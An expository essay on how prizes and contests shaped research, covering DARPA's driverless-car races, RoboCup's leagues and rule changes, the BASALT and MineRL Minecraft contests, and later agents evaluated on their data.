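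In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied the effect of prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for farm technology between 1839 and 1939. Prizes often go to technologies that people are already excited about, which makes the prizes look more effective than they are. But the Society chose some of its categories by a strict rotation, so the year a type of machine came up had little to do with how popular it was. The prizes drew many more entrants and seem to have raised the quality of patents, with medals mattering more than money. A shift of inventors from other work could not alone explain the gain.

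That last finding fits the DARPA races. If n teams have equal chances of winning a prize V, each can expect to win V / n on average, so a team that only wanted the money would spend no more than that. In 2005, with 23 finalists and a $2 million prize, this was about $87,000, barely enough to pay one engineer. Serious teams put in far more, so they must have wanted something else, such as fame, future jobs or the pleasure of beating their rivals. Urmson and colleagues add that DARPA's limited funding in 2007 encouraged teams to look for corporate sponsors, which they think helped build strong ties between universities and industry.

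Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) are more cautious in *Grand Innovation Prizes*. They followed a $10 million prize for highly efficient cars and found that running a prize, including defining what counts as winning, is harder than economic theory implied. But they studied only one prize and couldn't observe how car efficiency would have developed without it.

DARPA didn't rotate its topics, so nobody can repeat the farm machinery analysis on its contests. The evidence of a real effect is strongest for the cars. Hall built his sensor for the races, and Google recruited from them within two years, so the industry probably started some years earlier because of the prizes. There is little evidence of an effect for humanoid robots. The general models used to find software flaws would almost certainly have improved without a contest, since the entrants rented them from the companies that made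 them. The contest did have a small influence on those companies. Google was already working on the problem, but its Big Sleep project, which found a serious flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, chose that target because Team Atlanta had found a lesser flaw there during the semifinal.

### Plain goals, large budgets and a customer

A company that wanted to hire Boss's builders could watch the car drive instead of relying on DARPA's judging. A program's maintainer can check a reported flaw by running the input that triggers the crash. But someone who wants to know whether BASALT's best house-building agent is any good has to trust the contest's judges or find new ones, which makes outsiders slower to adopt a result.

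The contests' budgets also differed. Each finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models in the final alone. BASALT's entrants had four days on a single graphics card and competed for $11,000 in prizes in 2021. With a budget that small, a script is often the sensible choice. But a large budget doesn't ensure that a contest rewards new methods, since reliable engineering decided the AI Cyber Challenge.

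DARPA's contests also had a customer in mind. Electronic Design traces the driverless races to a demand from Congress that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The military came nowhere near that target, and the technology went to taxi and truck companies instead. So the military mattered mainly as a reason to fund the races, and the companies could use the results because moving people and goods was valuable to them too. Contests to predict votes on chatbot answers have a similar customer in AI developers, who need good reward models. BASALT's tasks, such as making a waterfall in Minecraft, had no such customer, so any wider use of its results depended on researchers who saw a use for them in their own work.

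## What RoboCup left behind

RoboCup, a yearly tournament for robots that play soccer, began in 1997 and still runs, whereas DARPA ended each of its challenges within a few years. RoboCup has even less of a customer than those challenges had, since nobody needs a robot that plays soccer. In *RoboCup*, the founders Kitano, Asada and colleagues called the tournament a landmark project, with the Apollo programme as their model. The goal itself would bring little economic benefit, but it was hard and exciting enough that people would have to invent useful technology to reach it.

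They also wanted to replace chess as the standard problem for comparing methods, now that the computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov. Chess players take turns and see the whole board, while a soccer robot gets noisy readings from part of the field, has to act immediately, and depends on teammates that each see something different.

RoboCup's original target was to beat Brazil's World Cup team, which the founders thought would take decades "if not centuries". The RoboCup Federation's *Objective* now sets a mid-21st-century deadline for autonomous humanoid robots to beat the reigning World Cup winners under FIFA's rules.

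No robot in 1997 came close, so the organisers divided the problem among leagues. Behnke (2006), in *Robot Competitions*, describes them. Simulated players let researchers work on tactics without hardware. Small wheeled robots played under overhead cameras, and larger ones carried their own sensors. From 1999, teams in one league all used the same Sony Aibo robot dogs, so only their software differed. (The Standard Platform League later did the same with a small humanoid called NAO.) Humanoids joined in 2002, and separate leagues covered rescue work and household chores. By 2006 the tournament had 440 teams from 36 countries. Behnke noticed that solutions such as team play moved from the simulated leagues to the physical ones as the hardware improved.

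### Rules that retire old tricks

Each league has a technical committee that reviews its rules every year and tries to bring them closer to real soccer. Baltes, Sadeghnejad and colleagues (2014), in *RoboCup Humanoid League Rule Developments 2002–2014 and Future Perspectives*, describe how the humanoid league's rules changed. In 2002, some robots could only move by remote control, so their goals counted half. By 2004, every robot played autonomously, and the league dropped the half-goal rule.

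A more contentious change restricted the robots' cameras. Team Osaka won year after year with robots whose head-mounted vision system covered all 360 degrees. Most participants came to feel that a humanoid should have human-like senses, so the league banned such cameras, along with lasers and other active distance sensors. Robots then had to choose where to point their cameras and keep track of the ball when it was out of view.

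The league also phased out colour cues. For years a robot could find the ball by searching the image for an orange blob. The committee removed the coloured poles beside the field, then made both goals the same colour, so robots could no longer use colour to tell the two ends apart. In 2015 it made the goals white and required the ball to be at least half white. *A Monocular Vision System for Playing Soccer in Low Color Information Environments* (2018) reports that simple colour sorting became unsuitable and describes a replacement that relied more on brightness and texture. Many teams later switched to neural networks.

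RoboCup introduced artificial grass in the same year, and robots that had walked well on carpet had to learn to walk again. *Child-sized 3D Printed igus Humanoid Open Platform* (2018) describes a robot that wore cleats to stay steady on blades 32 millimetres long. It walked at about 21 centimetres per second, though the cleats occasionally got caught. The ball also rolled less far on grass, so weak kicks that had worked on carpet were no longer enough.

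Some changes failed. Free kicks slowed the matches so much that the league dropped them after 2007, then brought them back ten years later. A plan from 2014 would have abolished the smallest size class by 2020, but in 2019 that class still drew more applications than the two larger ones combined. The RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022), a draft, therefore replaces fixed dates with conditions. A field of length L metres may grow once at least three teams have robots that can cross it in 20 seconds and kick the ball across half of it:

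walking speed > L / 20 metres per second

kicking distance > L / 2 metres

For a 9-metre field, this means a speed of 0.45 metres per second and a kick of 4.5 metres. The last step before a full-size pitch is a 65-metre field, which requires a speed of 3.25 metres per second and a kick of 32.5 metres.

### From Cornell to the warehouse

RoboCup's best-known commercial offshoot is Kiva Systems, which made warehouse robots. Each robot slides under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the item a customer has ordered. Raffaello D'Andrea, a Kiva co-founder, had run Cornell University's RoboCup team, which won the championship four times in five years. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million.

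Cornell's RoboCup robots, like Kiva's, were small and wheeled and had to move quickly without getting in one another's way. But D'Andrea says in Robohub's *Academic and industry collaboration (Part 4)* (2014) that his research did not lead directly to Kiva. Kiva instead drew on "the knowledge, experience, and architectures" from RoboCup, and many of its first hires were his former RoboCup students, who had learned to build mechanics, electronics and software together, to a deadline. Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Pack and Play* quotes a former intern's estimate that a third of Kiva's 30 or so employees at the time came from Cornell, though about half came from MIT.

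The idea for the business came from Mick Mountz, an entrepreneur who was already trying to solve the warehouse problem when he met D'Andrea in 2003. Mountz could presumably have found other engineers, but through RoboCup he got engineers who had spent years making fleets of robots work, which probably saved Kiva time.

### Keepaway, shared code and household robots

*Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) calls the simulation league a pioneer of reinforcement learning within RoboCup. In 2001, Peter Stone and Richard Sutton introduced keepaway, a smaller version of the game that runs on the league's simulator. Three players try to keep the ball from two opponents inside a small square. Programmers supply basic skills such as passing and running into space, and the player with the ball learns when to hold it and whom to pass to. The reward is the time until the team loses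 the ball.

Keepaway became a common test for learning algorithms, partly because it left out most of soccer. A researcher could run thousands of short episodes without a robot, an opponent or a referee. Researchers also used it to study whether a program that had learned three against two would learn four against three faster, a kind of transfer that BASALT barely tested.

Teams also reused each other's code, most easily when their robots were identical. B-Human, a joint team of the University of Bremen and the German research centre DFKI, publishes its software, and Baltes and colleagues report that many teams in the Standard Platform League built on it. Shared code was less immediately useful in the Humanoid League, where robots differed, but some of it was still reused. *The NUbots Team Description Paper 2015* (2015) describes how the team moved to that league in 2012, brought its own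 vision and localisation software, and adapted B-Human's walk to a different robot.

RoboCup@Home, where robots do chores in a mock apartment, seems to have taken in more technology than it passed on. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues, who had competed and refereed there for years, report in *RoboCup@Home* (2019) that two teams used the free software framework ROS in 2010. By 2014, 80 percent of teams used it, and every team in the open league planned to use it for 2018. ROS came from the company Willow Garage, and the league's face recognition and neural networks also came largely from outside.

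In the league's open events, where teams chose what to show, robots watered plants, poured pancake mixture and helped a person carry a table. When the organisers made many of these feats into standard tests, few teams attempted them. The referees attributed this to the fact that teams can adjust everything at the last minute in an open event. This finding could also help a company decide whether to believe a video of a household robot.

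### What the critics say

Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) make the main case against RoboCup in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*. Fair play requires exact rules, which encourage teams to build only for those rules. At the 1999 tournament, one of the three had to repaint centre lines at two in the morning because they were 2 millimetres too wide and a team said its vision system could not cope. In the league for small wheeled robots, teams relied on devices that fired the ball at great speed or held it against the robot as the robot turned. These devices are easier to build than intelligent play and have no equivalent in human soccer.

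Yearly rule changes should fix this, but the teams help write the rules, and a team that has spent years on a kicking device has good reason to defend it. The organisers also had a motive to keep the devices, because the public likes fast matches. In 2013, RoboCup's own trustees complained that progress had been incremental and told all the leagues to be bolder.

Anderson and colleagues ran a rival event, HuroCup, so they had an interest in the comparison. Their remedy was to make each robot compete in several different events. In 2009 one robot had to enter eight, including a marathon, basketball and weightlifting, for a combined score. A special throwing motor helps in basketball but only adds weight in the marathon. When many teams used infrared sensors to spot obstacles, the organisers added holes and gates that such sensors detect poorly, and fewer teams then used the sensors.

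Another complaint is that it is hard to tell from a match why a team won. Behnke, who favours competitions, concedes this. A robot may play badly because it misjudged the ball, chose the wrong action or had a faulty motor. Behnke took Team Osaka's third overall title in a row as evidence that RoboCup measures performance objectively. It probably does, but the titles couldn't show how much of Osaka's success came from the camera that the league later banned.

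Luck also matters when teams are close. If one team averages two goals a match, its opponent averages 1.5, and goals come at random, the weaker team wins about 29 percent of the matches and draws another 22 percent. Simulated teams can replay a fixture many times, so *Simulation leagues* (2014) could compare the rankings produced by different tournament formats with rankings from a very large number of games. The formats of the 2012 and 2013 finals produced rankings further from that benchmark than a hybrid format would have.

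Organisers can also test abilities separately. The European contest RoCKIn scored whole tasks and single abilities in different events, according to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023). RoboCup@Home gave speech its own test when its robots seemed unable to hear commands. The best team scored 87 percent, and the committee concluded that the robots' main trouble was interpreting commands, not recognising words, a distinction that an overall score for serving drinks would not have revealed.

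### The humanoid leagues in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the RoboCup Federation reorganised the tournament around humanoids. *Re-Imagining RoboCup* (Visser, 2025) announced that the Standard Platform League would merge with the smallest humanoid class. The leagues for wheeled and simulated players will hold their last international competitions in 2027, though they may continue at regional events.

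The robots were changing quickly too. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot that the 2024 adult-size champions designed themselves. In 2026, 38 of the 59 humanoid teams used robots from one Beijing company, Booster Robotics, and teams using them won all three size divisions, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026). The league penalised bought robots by 20 percent in 2002, but the federation now negotiates with manufacturers to supply them.

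Tsinghua University won the adult-sized title in 2025 and the large division in 2026. B-Human won the middle division, scoring 73 goals and conceding 3 in eight matches. On 5 July 2026, it beat HTWK Robots 4:0 in the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoids. The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) presents the match as a milestone. B-Human's robots can walk at up to 2 metres per second, which meets the roadmap's speed condition for a 40-metre field but is far too slow to compete with a human professional.

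### Old code on a new robot

B-Human had won twelve world titles before 2026, mostly with software that it extended from year to year. A critic could reasonably say that such a team wins because of the code it inherits, and that newcomers must either copy that code or start years behind. In 2026 the team moved to a robot twice as tall and more than three times as heavy as the NAO, which was an unplanned test of how useful the old code was.

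*B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes how much of the team's earlier software it could reuse on its Booster robots. The software that estimates the positions of the robot, its teammates and the ball needed little more than new values for sizes and speeds. The team had to replace its ball and robot detectors and all of the robots' movements, and it used reinforcement learning to train new ways of walking, kicking and getting up. It attributes its success to combining its old team play with the new movements. Nobody tested the two separately, but HTWK also used Booster robots and lost the final to B-Human 6:0, so better hardware does not explain that result.

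Some of the team play was older still and came from other leagues. One task is to assign ten players to ten positions so that the longest walk is as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. B-Human used to try every assignment. Six players can be assigned in 720 ways, but ten can be assigned in 3,628,800, and checking them all took about 150 milliseconds, far too long for robots that update their plans 60 times a second.

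Patrick MacAlpine and colleagues had published a way around this for simulated soccer. The program replaces the distances, from shortest to longest, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones (8 is more than 1 + 2 + 4), so the assignment with the lowest total gives priority to avoiding the longest walks. A standard algorithm finds that total about 7,000 times faster than trying every assignment. Hasselbring and colleagues add that their overall approach to tactics resembles systems from the simulated and small wheeled leagues of more than 20 years ago. Behnke's expectation about team play was right, although the humanoids took a long time to catch up.

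### What the extra years gained

A long-running contest can change the task after a trick has won. BASALT never did this, though after GoUp's house-building script won in 2022, a third edition could have set a bridge-building task. But such changes make progress harder to measure. In RoboCup@Home, the best score for handling objects fell from 42.5 percent in 2015 to 6 percent in 2017, after the tests became much harder, and Matamoros and colleagues warn that comparing scores from different years can't show how much the robots have improved.

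People also need time. D'Andrea's students had several seasons to get good at building robot teams. Publication records from the early 2000s suggest that people who presented papers at RoboCup tended to publish less in robotics journals at first and more a year or two later. The later increase may only reflect that ambitious researchers are more likely to enter, though, and citation counts showed no clear gain.

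RoboCup has run for decades, but it did not produce most of the technology its teams now use. Neural networks for vision, for example, came largely from elsewhere. When these networks became practical, RoboCup was still running and had experienced teams and software that could use them. In the 2022 BASALT competition, attempts to learn from human preferences did badly. A few more editions might have shown whether the idea was poor or the teams had just run out of time.

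## What later researchers took from the Minecraft contests

In October 2026, almost four years after the second BASALT contest, Ryu and colleagues at MIT trained and tested a new agent using the contest's recordings and test worlds. This supports the view that a contest's data stays useful longer than its entries. Some of the learned entries were also reused, mostly by the people who had built them. In the same later papers, GoUp's winning scripts appear only for comparison.

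### Keeping the tasks alive

Milani and colleagues released the dataset BEDD in 2023 so that researchers could keep working on the four tasks after the contests ended. Its nearly 14,000 videos of human players contain 26 million images, each paired with the player's actions. In 95 percent of the attempts, the player ended the game deliberately instead of dying or running out of time. Milani and colleagues count this as success, which is generous because a player can also end the game after doing the task badly.

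The 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 judging contain 27,905 verdicts, because each form had several questions. BEDD also includes the videos the judges watched, so a researcher with a new agent can pay judges to compare it with GoUp or a human expert without getting the old programs to run. A valid comparison cost just under $5 in 2022, and each player took part in about 360 comparisons, so judging one new agent as thoroughly would cost roughly $1,750.

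Milani and colleagues also wrote rules for using the tasks as a benchmark. The agent may see only the pixels, nobody may alter the environments, and people must make the final judgement. They wrote these rules because many researchers had claimed to solve the diamond task from the older Minecraft contest after giving their agents hidden data or simplifying the game. To keep results comparable, they also published the test worlds, eleven for each task, but this means anybody can now practise in worlds that the contest kept hidden.

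BEDD's example of a learning agent also comes from the contest. It uses much the same method as voggite, the team that placed third in 2022, and Milani and colleagues link to that team's code. A newcomer can run the example on recordings of another task, which would be impossible with GoUp's scripts.

### UniTeam's search after the contest

UniTeam's agent, which came second in 2022, searched the recordings for moments similar to its current situation and copied what the person had done. The team later named this method ZIP, for "zero-shot imitation policy". *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) tested it on finding caves, using only 100 of the 5,466 recordings. Preparing these took 32 minutes on one graphics card, while fine-tuning VPT on them took two to three and a half hours. ZIP found a cave in 43 percent of its attempts.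 The fine-tuned VPT agents succeeded in 24 to 33 percent, depending on network size, and GAIL never succeeded.

The team ran this test itself, in twenty worlds it had picked, and used its own program to decide whether the agent was in a cave. But when Ryu and colleagues scored UniTeam's entry two years later, it again beat the cloned baseline at finding caves, 64 percent to 27 percent.

The next paper took the search outside Minecraft. Malato and Hautamäki (2024), in *Online Adaptation for Enhancing Imitation Learning Policies*, used ten simple 3D tasks, such as getting through a maze, with 20 recordings of each. ZIP did well on all of them except one that requires two steps in the right order. To cope with situations that the recordings don't cover, they combined the search with an agent trained by imitation. The search finds the k most similar moments in the recordings and counts what the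 expert did in them. Each possible action then gets a weight:

weight = k × (trained agent's probability) + (number of the k moments in which the expert chose it)

Suppose the trained agent would turn left 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent. In the ten most similar moments, the expert turned left twice and right eight times. The weights are 6 + 2 = 8 for left and 4 + 8 = 12 for right, so the agent now turns right about 60 percent of the time. The combination matched or beat the trained agent alone on every task, though Malato and Hautamäki concede that copying the expert directly is likely to work better still. They expect the combination to be useful in more complex tasks.

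*Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (Malato and Hautamäki, 2025) uses the same idea to predict what a game will look like next. The program finds similar moments in the recordings and checks what followed them. In a racing game, agents that planned with this method generally did better than those that used PlaNet, an established learned predictor. In Minecraft, some versions produced unusable pictures, and Malato and Hautamäki conclude that the method suits small games better than games with a vast number of possible situations.

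ZIP has therefore transferred to new settings, though only simple ones. All three papers come from members of the original team, so they show that the contest gave its entrants a lasting research topic, which is a weaker result than adoption by outside researchers.

The influence of software is harder to trace, because people often use code without mentioning it. For example, another group could save weeks by using KABasalt's work on connecting VPT to existing reinforcement learning software, and never mention it in a paper.

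### Two doctoral theses

Members of two leading teams included their entries in their doctoral theses. David Watkins belonged to KAIROS, the winning team of 2021. His thesis, *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (Watkins, 2022), describes robots that find an object, work out its shape and pick it up. The navigation chapter includes a BASALT experiment, and an appendix presents KAIROS's work on the contest. Watkins had begun the research in January 2020, more than a year before the first contest opened, so BASALT served as another test for an existing project.

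The contest is more central to the thesis *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024), where Voggite is one of four main contributions, alongside a navigation planner, a reinforcement learning algorithm and a system that uses a language model to write code for driving a car. Ishida thanks the BASALT organisers, especially Anssi Kanervisto of Microsoft Research, for help with technical questions. Ishida spent the last months of the doctorate as an intern on Microsoft Research's game team, whose members included Sam Devlin, an adviser to the 2022 contest.

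The contest may have helped Ishida get that internship. But Ishida had also worked with Oxford's RoboCup team and entered a hackathon, and someone that active might well have got it without the contest. Watkins and Ishida were already doing doctorates on closely related subjects, so for a funder who wants to draw new people into the field, they are weaker evidence than someone who had never worked on such problems before BASALT.

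### An agent that plans in video

Mirror, a new agent from MIT, plays Minecraft using two networks. The first, a video planner with 14 billion parameters, generates a short video of what should happen next if the player is good at the task. The second determines which keys and mouse movements would make that happen. Most learned Minecraft agents instead go straight from the picture on the screen to a key press.

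The planner started as a general video model from the chip company Nvidia. Ryu and colleagues trained it further on 2,946 hours of Minecraft recordings that OpenAI had collected for VPT, and then on the contest's demonstrations of each task. In the main version of Mirror, neither network learns from the key presses in these recordings. The second network starts out knowing nothing about the controls and learns them by playing:

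1. The planner looks at the recent frames and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video.
2. The second network guesses the matching actions, and the agent carries them out with some random changes.
3. The agent records what really happened, which early in training is usually not what the planner intended.
4. The second network trains on the real outcome and the real actions, so even a failed attempt gives it a correct example of what those keys do.

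If the plan shows water pouring from the bucket and the network hasn't learned which button does this, the agent gets stuck. The planner keeps generating much the same video from wherever the agent is standing until one of the random changes produces the right click. The network learns from that success and can output the right click without a random change next time. Ryu and colleagues needed only five hours of game time, or 360,000 steps, to reach the results below.

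They compared Mirror with three 2022 entries, the cloned baseline and several newer systems. VIPER also learns from video without recorded actions, by rewarding an agent when its play looks likely to a video model. STEVE-1, GROOT, JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA are Minecraft agents that other groups published between 2023 and 2025. These are the success rates:

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
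| Mirror, without recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| VIPER | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022 entry) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloned VPT baseline | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GROOT | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHA | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
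| GoUp (scripts) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The KAIROS agent here is the one that learned partly from preference comparisons, not the scripted winner of 2021.

### How much the new scores can bear

Ryu and colleagues used the contest's eleven test worlds for each task, and every agent's score is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests a single attempt per world. If so, Mirror found nine caves and UniTeam seven. If the two were equally good, Mirror would still lead by two or more about a quarter of the time. The scores of zero are uncertain too. An agent that can build an acceptable pen in a fifth of all worlds would fail in all eleven about 9 percent of the time, so GoUp's two pens are weak evidence that it is better at the task than the agents that built none. GoUp also built ten houses while the others built none, and that difference is far too large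 to attribute to chance.

Ryu and colleagues say they took the episodes of the contest's agents directly from BEDD, so GoUp's 91 percent seems to be a new score for its 2022 recordings, not the result of new runs. We cannot tell from it whether the scripts would still run or how they would do in other worlds.

Fixed criteria replaced the human judges, contrary to BEDD's rules. An agent succeeded at the cave task if it entered a cave or a ravine. For the waterfall task, it had to place the water and have the waterfall in view in the final frame. For Mirror, running out of time counted as taking the picture. Ryu and colleagues give no equivalent rule for the pen and house tasks.

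These criteria leave out the questions of taste that made the tasks interesting, such as whether a waterfall was beautiful. On houses, GoUp is only 9 points behind the humans in the new table, but the 2022 judges saw a wide gap. A house can evidently pass a yes-or-no test and still look much worse than one a person built. Milani and colleagues had warned about this in 2023, using GoUp's waterfalls as their example.

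Of the 2022 teams in the table, UniTeam scores highest on caves and GoUp on the other three tasks, which matches the judges' rankings. This is a useful check on the judges, although it provides little evidence about the lower-placed teams they ranked closely.

### Where Mirror's advantage came from

Recorded actions made little difference to Mirror. The version that used them succeeded in one more world on the cave task and one more on the waterfall task than the version that didn't. Both versions share the planner and differ in how the second network learned the controls, so their results probably come mostly from the planner and its training on video.

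The amount of Minecraft video can't be the whole explanation. VPT, which UniTeam, KAIROS and the baseline all used, had trained on about 70,000 hours of online footage, more than twenty times as much as Mirror's planner. But Mirror's planner is far larger than VPT, had learned from other kinds of video first, and predicts pictures, while VPT predicts key presses. Ryu and colleagues did not test these differences one at a time on the contest's tasks.

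Computing power differed as well. Training the planner on the Minecraft recordings took about 4,700 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H200 chips. The 2022 rules allowed four days on one much slower card, or 96 hours. (Entrants did not have to pay for VPT's original training either, so the gap in what each side had to spend is wider than the gap in what each agent had behind it.)

Mirror learned what people wanted from demonstrations alone, without comparisons, ratings or corrections, so its success is not evidence for or against learning from preferences.

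It is less clear why Mirror failed at pens and houses. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the houses, since BEDD has 85 hours of house-building, nearly as much as its 91 hours of cave-finding. But a person needs about six and a half minutes to build a house, compared with one minute to find a cave, and Mirror's planner has direct access to only the last 12 seconds of play. Earlier information can still reach it indirectly, but may not include which walls are finished.

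Ryu and colleagues also tested the agent on new tasks, which the contest had barely done. They typed short instructions such as "chop down the tree" and gave it 30 seconds for each, with no demonstrations of those tasks. Across ten tasks, the version that had taught itself the controls succeeded 64 percent of the time, against 3 percent for an agent trained by behavioural cloning. The self-taught version chopped down the tree every time but placed blocks on request in only 30 percent of attempts, which suggests it would struggle to build a house.

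### Agents that build by writing code

General-purpose models also do much worse in Minecraft when a task has several steps. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can read images on exploration tasks. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 78 percent of the one-step tasks but only 24 percent of the tasks with unstated steps, such as preparing the right tool before mining a block.

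A language model can avoid much of the difficulty of building by writing code that places specific blocks at specific coordinates, so the model doesn't have to aim a camera or recognise flat ground in a picture. BASALT's rules would have prohibited this because it depends on information about the world that isn't in the pixels.

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 723 building tasks. Some required a house with particular materials, a set number of rooms or wheelchair access. Programs checked the results for problems such as floating blocks. GPT-5 mini passed every check on 39.6 percent of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on 38.3 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 26.6 percent. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering achieved about 90 percent on a sample of 25 tasks. All three models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

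The models could beat the people when a task was mainly arithmetic. Given 56 planks and told to build the largest possible cabin, the models often made a cube four blocks wide with a hollow two blocks wide inside it, which uses exactly 64 − 8 = 56 planks. Neither person found this solution.

Agents that write code can therefore build houses, though in these tests they often broke part of the specification. BASALT's version also requires the house to match the village's style and leave neighbours' houses undamaged, and a judge decides whether the site is sensible. Lee and colleagues' tasks have none of these requirements, so even a perfect score on them would not show that a model could build a house that suits its village.

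## How contest rules change what gets rewarded

BASALT's entrants could use almost any method, and both winners relied on scripts. Many of BASALT's organisers also ran MineRL Diamond, an older Minecraft contest with nearly the opposite rules. From 2019 to 2021, they banned hand-written behaviour, checked the entrants' code for it, and retrained the finalists' agents themselves.

### Banning scripts

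A Diamond agent starts in a random place with nothing and has 15 minutes to find a diamond. It first has to chop wood, make a series of tools and smelt iron. The rewards rise from one point for the first log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. The steps before the diamond add up to 547 points. The game counts the points automatically, so the contest needed no human judges.

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules of the first edition. An agent could learn when to switch from chopping to crafting, but teams could not program it to switch after a certain number of logs. Training was limited to 8 million frames, or about 110 hours of play. For the final round, teams submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it from scratch for six days in a version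 of the game with new textures and altered controls. The organisers also deleted any file over 4 megabytes, in case it contained a pre-trained network.

Limits on time and frames are easy to enforce because a computer can count them. The ban on hand-written knowledge took far more work to enforce. Entrants kept asking what it covered, and a committee spent more hours than expected reading code. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that some teams still used small hand-shaped routines.

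In 2020 the organisers therefore disguised the agent's actions and inventory. A neural network converted each into 64 numbers with no readable meaning, and the organisers changed this encoding before the final round. A programmer can't script "craft a pickaxe" without knowing which numbers represent it. The rules in *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) also prohibited any attempt to get around the disguise.

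At least four of the top nine teams in the first round responded with the same technique, k-means clustering. It sorts the actions in the human recordings into, say, 120 groups of similar actions, and the agent then chooses among the groups. Unlike a fence-building script, teams could use this technique in any game with complicated controls, although part of its purpose here was to solve a problem that the organisers had created.

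The nine best final scores averaged 25.8 in 2019 and 16.4 in 2020. The real drop was larger, because the 2020 average includes a score of 72.5 from the first-placed team, which the organisers later disqualified for breaking the rules. Without that team, the average is about 8. The disguise, the retraining and the code review all failed to catch the violation before the organisers published their report.

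For 2021 they kept the restricted track and added an open one, in which teams could script whatever they liked and train for as long as they could afford. Several teams entered both. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, give these scores:

| Team | Open track | Restricted track, final round |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 76.97 |
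| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 8.84 |

Here the same teams attempted the same task in the same year under both sets of rules, which never happened in BASALT. Their scores differed enormously between the two, and the top two teams swapped places.

Scripts explain only part of the gap. X3's open entry learned to chop trees and used a script for everything else, and it found a diamond in 10 percent of its games. WinOrGoHome's open entry learned much more. The team designed 20 useful actions and a detailed reward by hand, then trained the agent on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the restricted limit. The agent found 21 diamonds in 100 games. So the open track rewarded computing power as well as knowledge of Minecraft.

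Kanervisto and colleagues note that crafting takes a single if-then statement, whereas finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program. KAIROS and GoUp divided their work in much the same way, separating what was easy to program from what was hard.

The open track also affected who took part. Total submissions rose from 490 to 1,190, although registered participants fell from 707 to 468. In the restricted track, 36 entries scored above zero before the final round, the same as the year before, so the open track apparently didn't draw entrants away. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend running both, with larger prizes for the harder, restricted track.

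BASALT's freedom of method was much easier to administer. Shah and colleagues faced almost no questions about the rules in 2021, because any way of solving a task counted as progress. For a contest about learning, though, a restricted track seems worth the trouble, mostly because retraining with changed controls breaks any script that depends on the old ones, even if no reviewer spots it. Guss and colleagues suggest going further by training the same code on a different game, which would directly test transfer to a new setting.

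### Paying for research as well as rank

A team can usually place well in a contest without doing what the organisers hoped for. In their report on BASALT 2022, Milani and colleagues describe strict rules and research prizes as two ways to address this. They chose prizes because rules require so much checking and explaining.

Each of five advisers gave $1,000 to one team after reading about its method and watching its agent. They could also look up the scores. UniTeam and KABasalt each received two awards and KAIROS received one. KABasalt and KAIROS had both scored slightly below the cloned baseline. The advisers generally preferred elegant, ambitious approaches, even when the agents did badly.

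The prize money probably didn't change what anyone built. The top three teams shared $14,000, half of which went to first place, so a team that mainly wanted money had good reason to write scripts. The research prizes probably went to people who would have tried something ambitious anyway.

The advisers' choices look mixed in hindsight. UniTeam's search method led to several more papers, but finishing second had already drawn attention to it. A research prize is most useful when it draws attention to a good idea that placed badly, and clear cases of this are hard to find in the Minecraft contests. In 2021 the organisers gave their creativity prize to NotYourRL, whose reward model had made no visible difference to its agent. An adviser who reads a description can see that an idea is interesting, but can't tell whether it failed because it was wrong or because the team ran out of time.

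In 2019, Diamond's organisers gave one research prize to a team that had learned only from human recordings and another to a team that had used none, hoping that later entrants would explore both extremes. The two teams had finished second and ninth.

### Hiding the tasks

The Concordia contest, held at NeurIPS in 2024, might have pleased the critic who wanted BASALT's designers not to know the tasks in advance. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how entrants built agents that deal with other agents in written scenes, where merchants haggle over prices, workers decide whether to strike, or friends try to agree on a pub. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so nobody could win by paying for a better one. Teams could only improve the code around the model,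 such as the agent's memory and the way it prepared information for the model.

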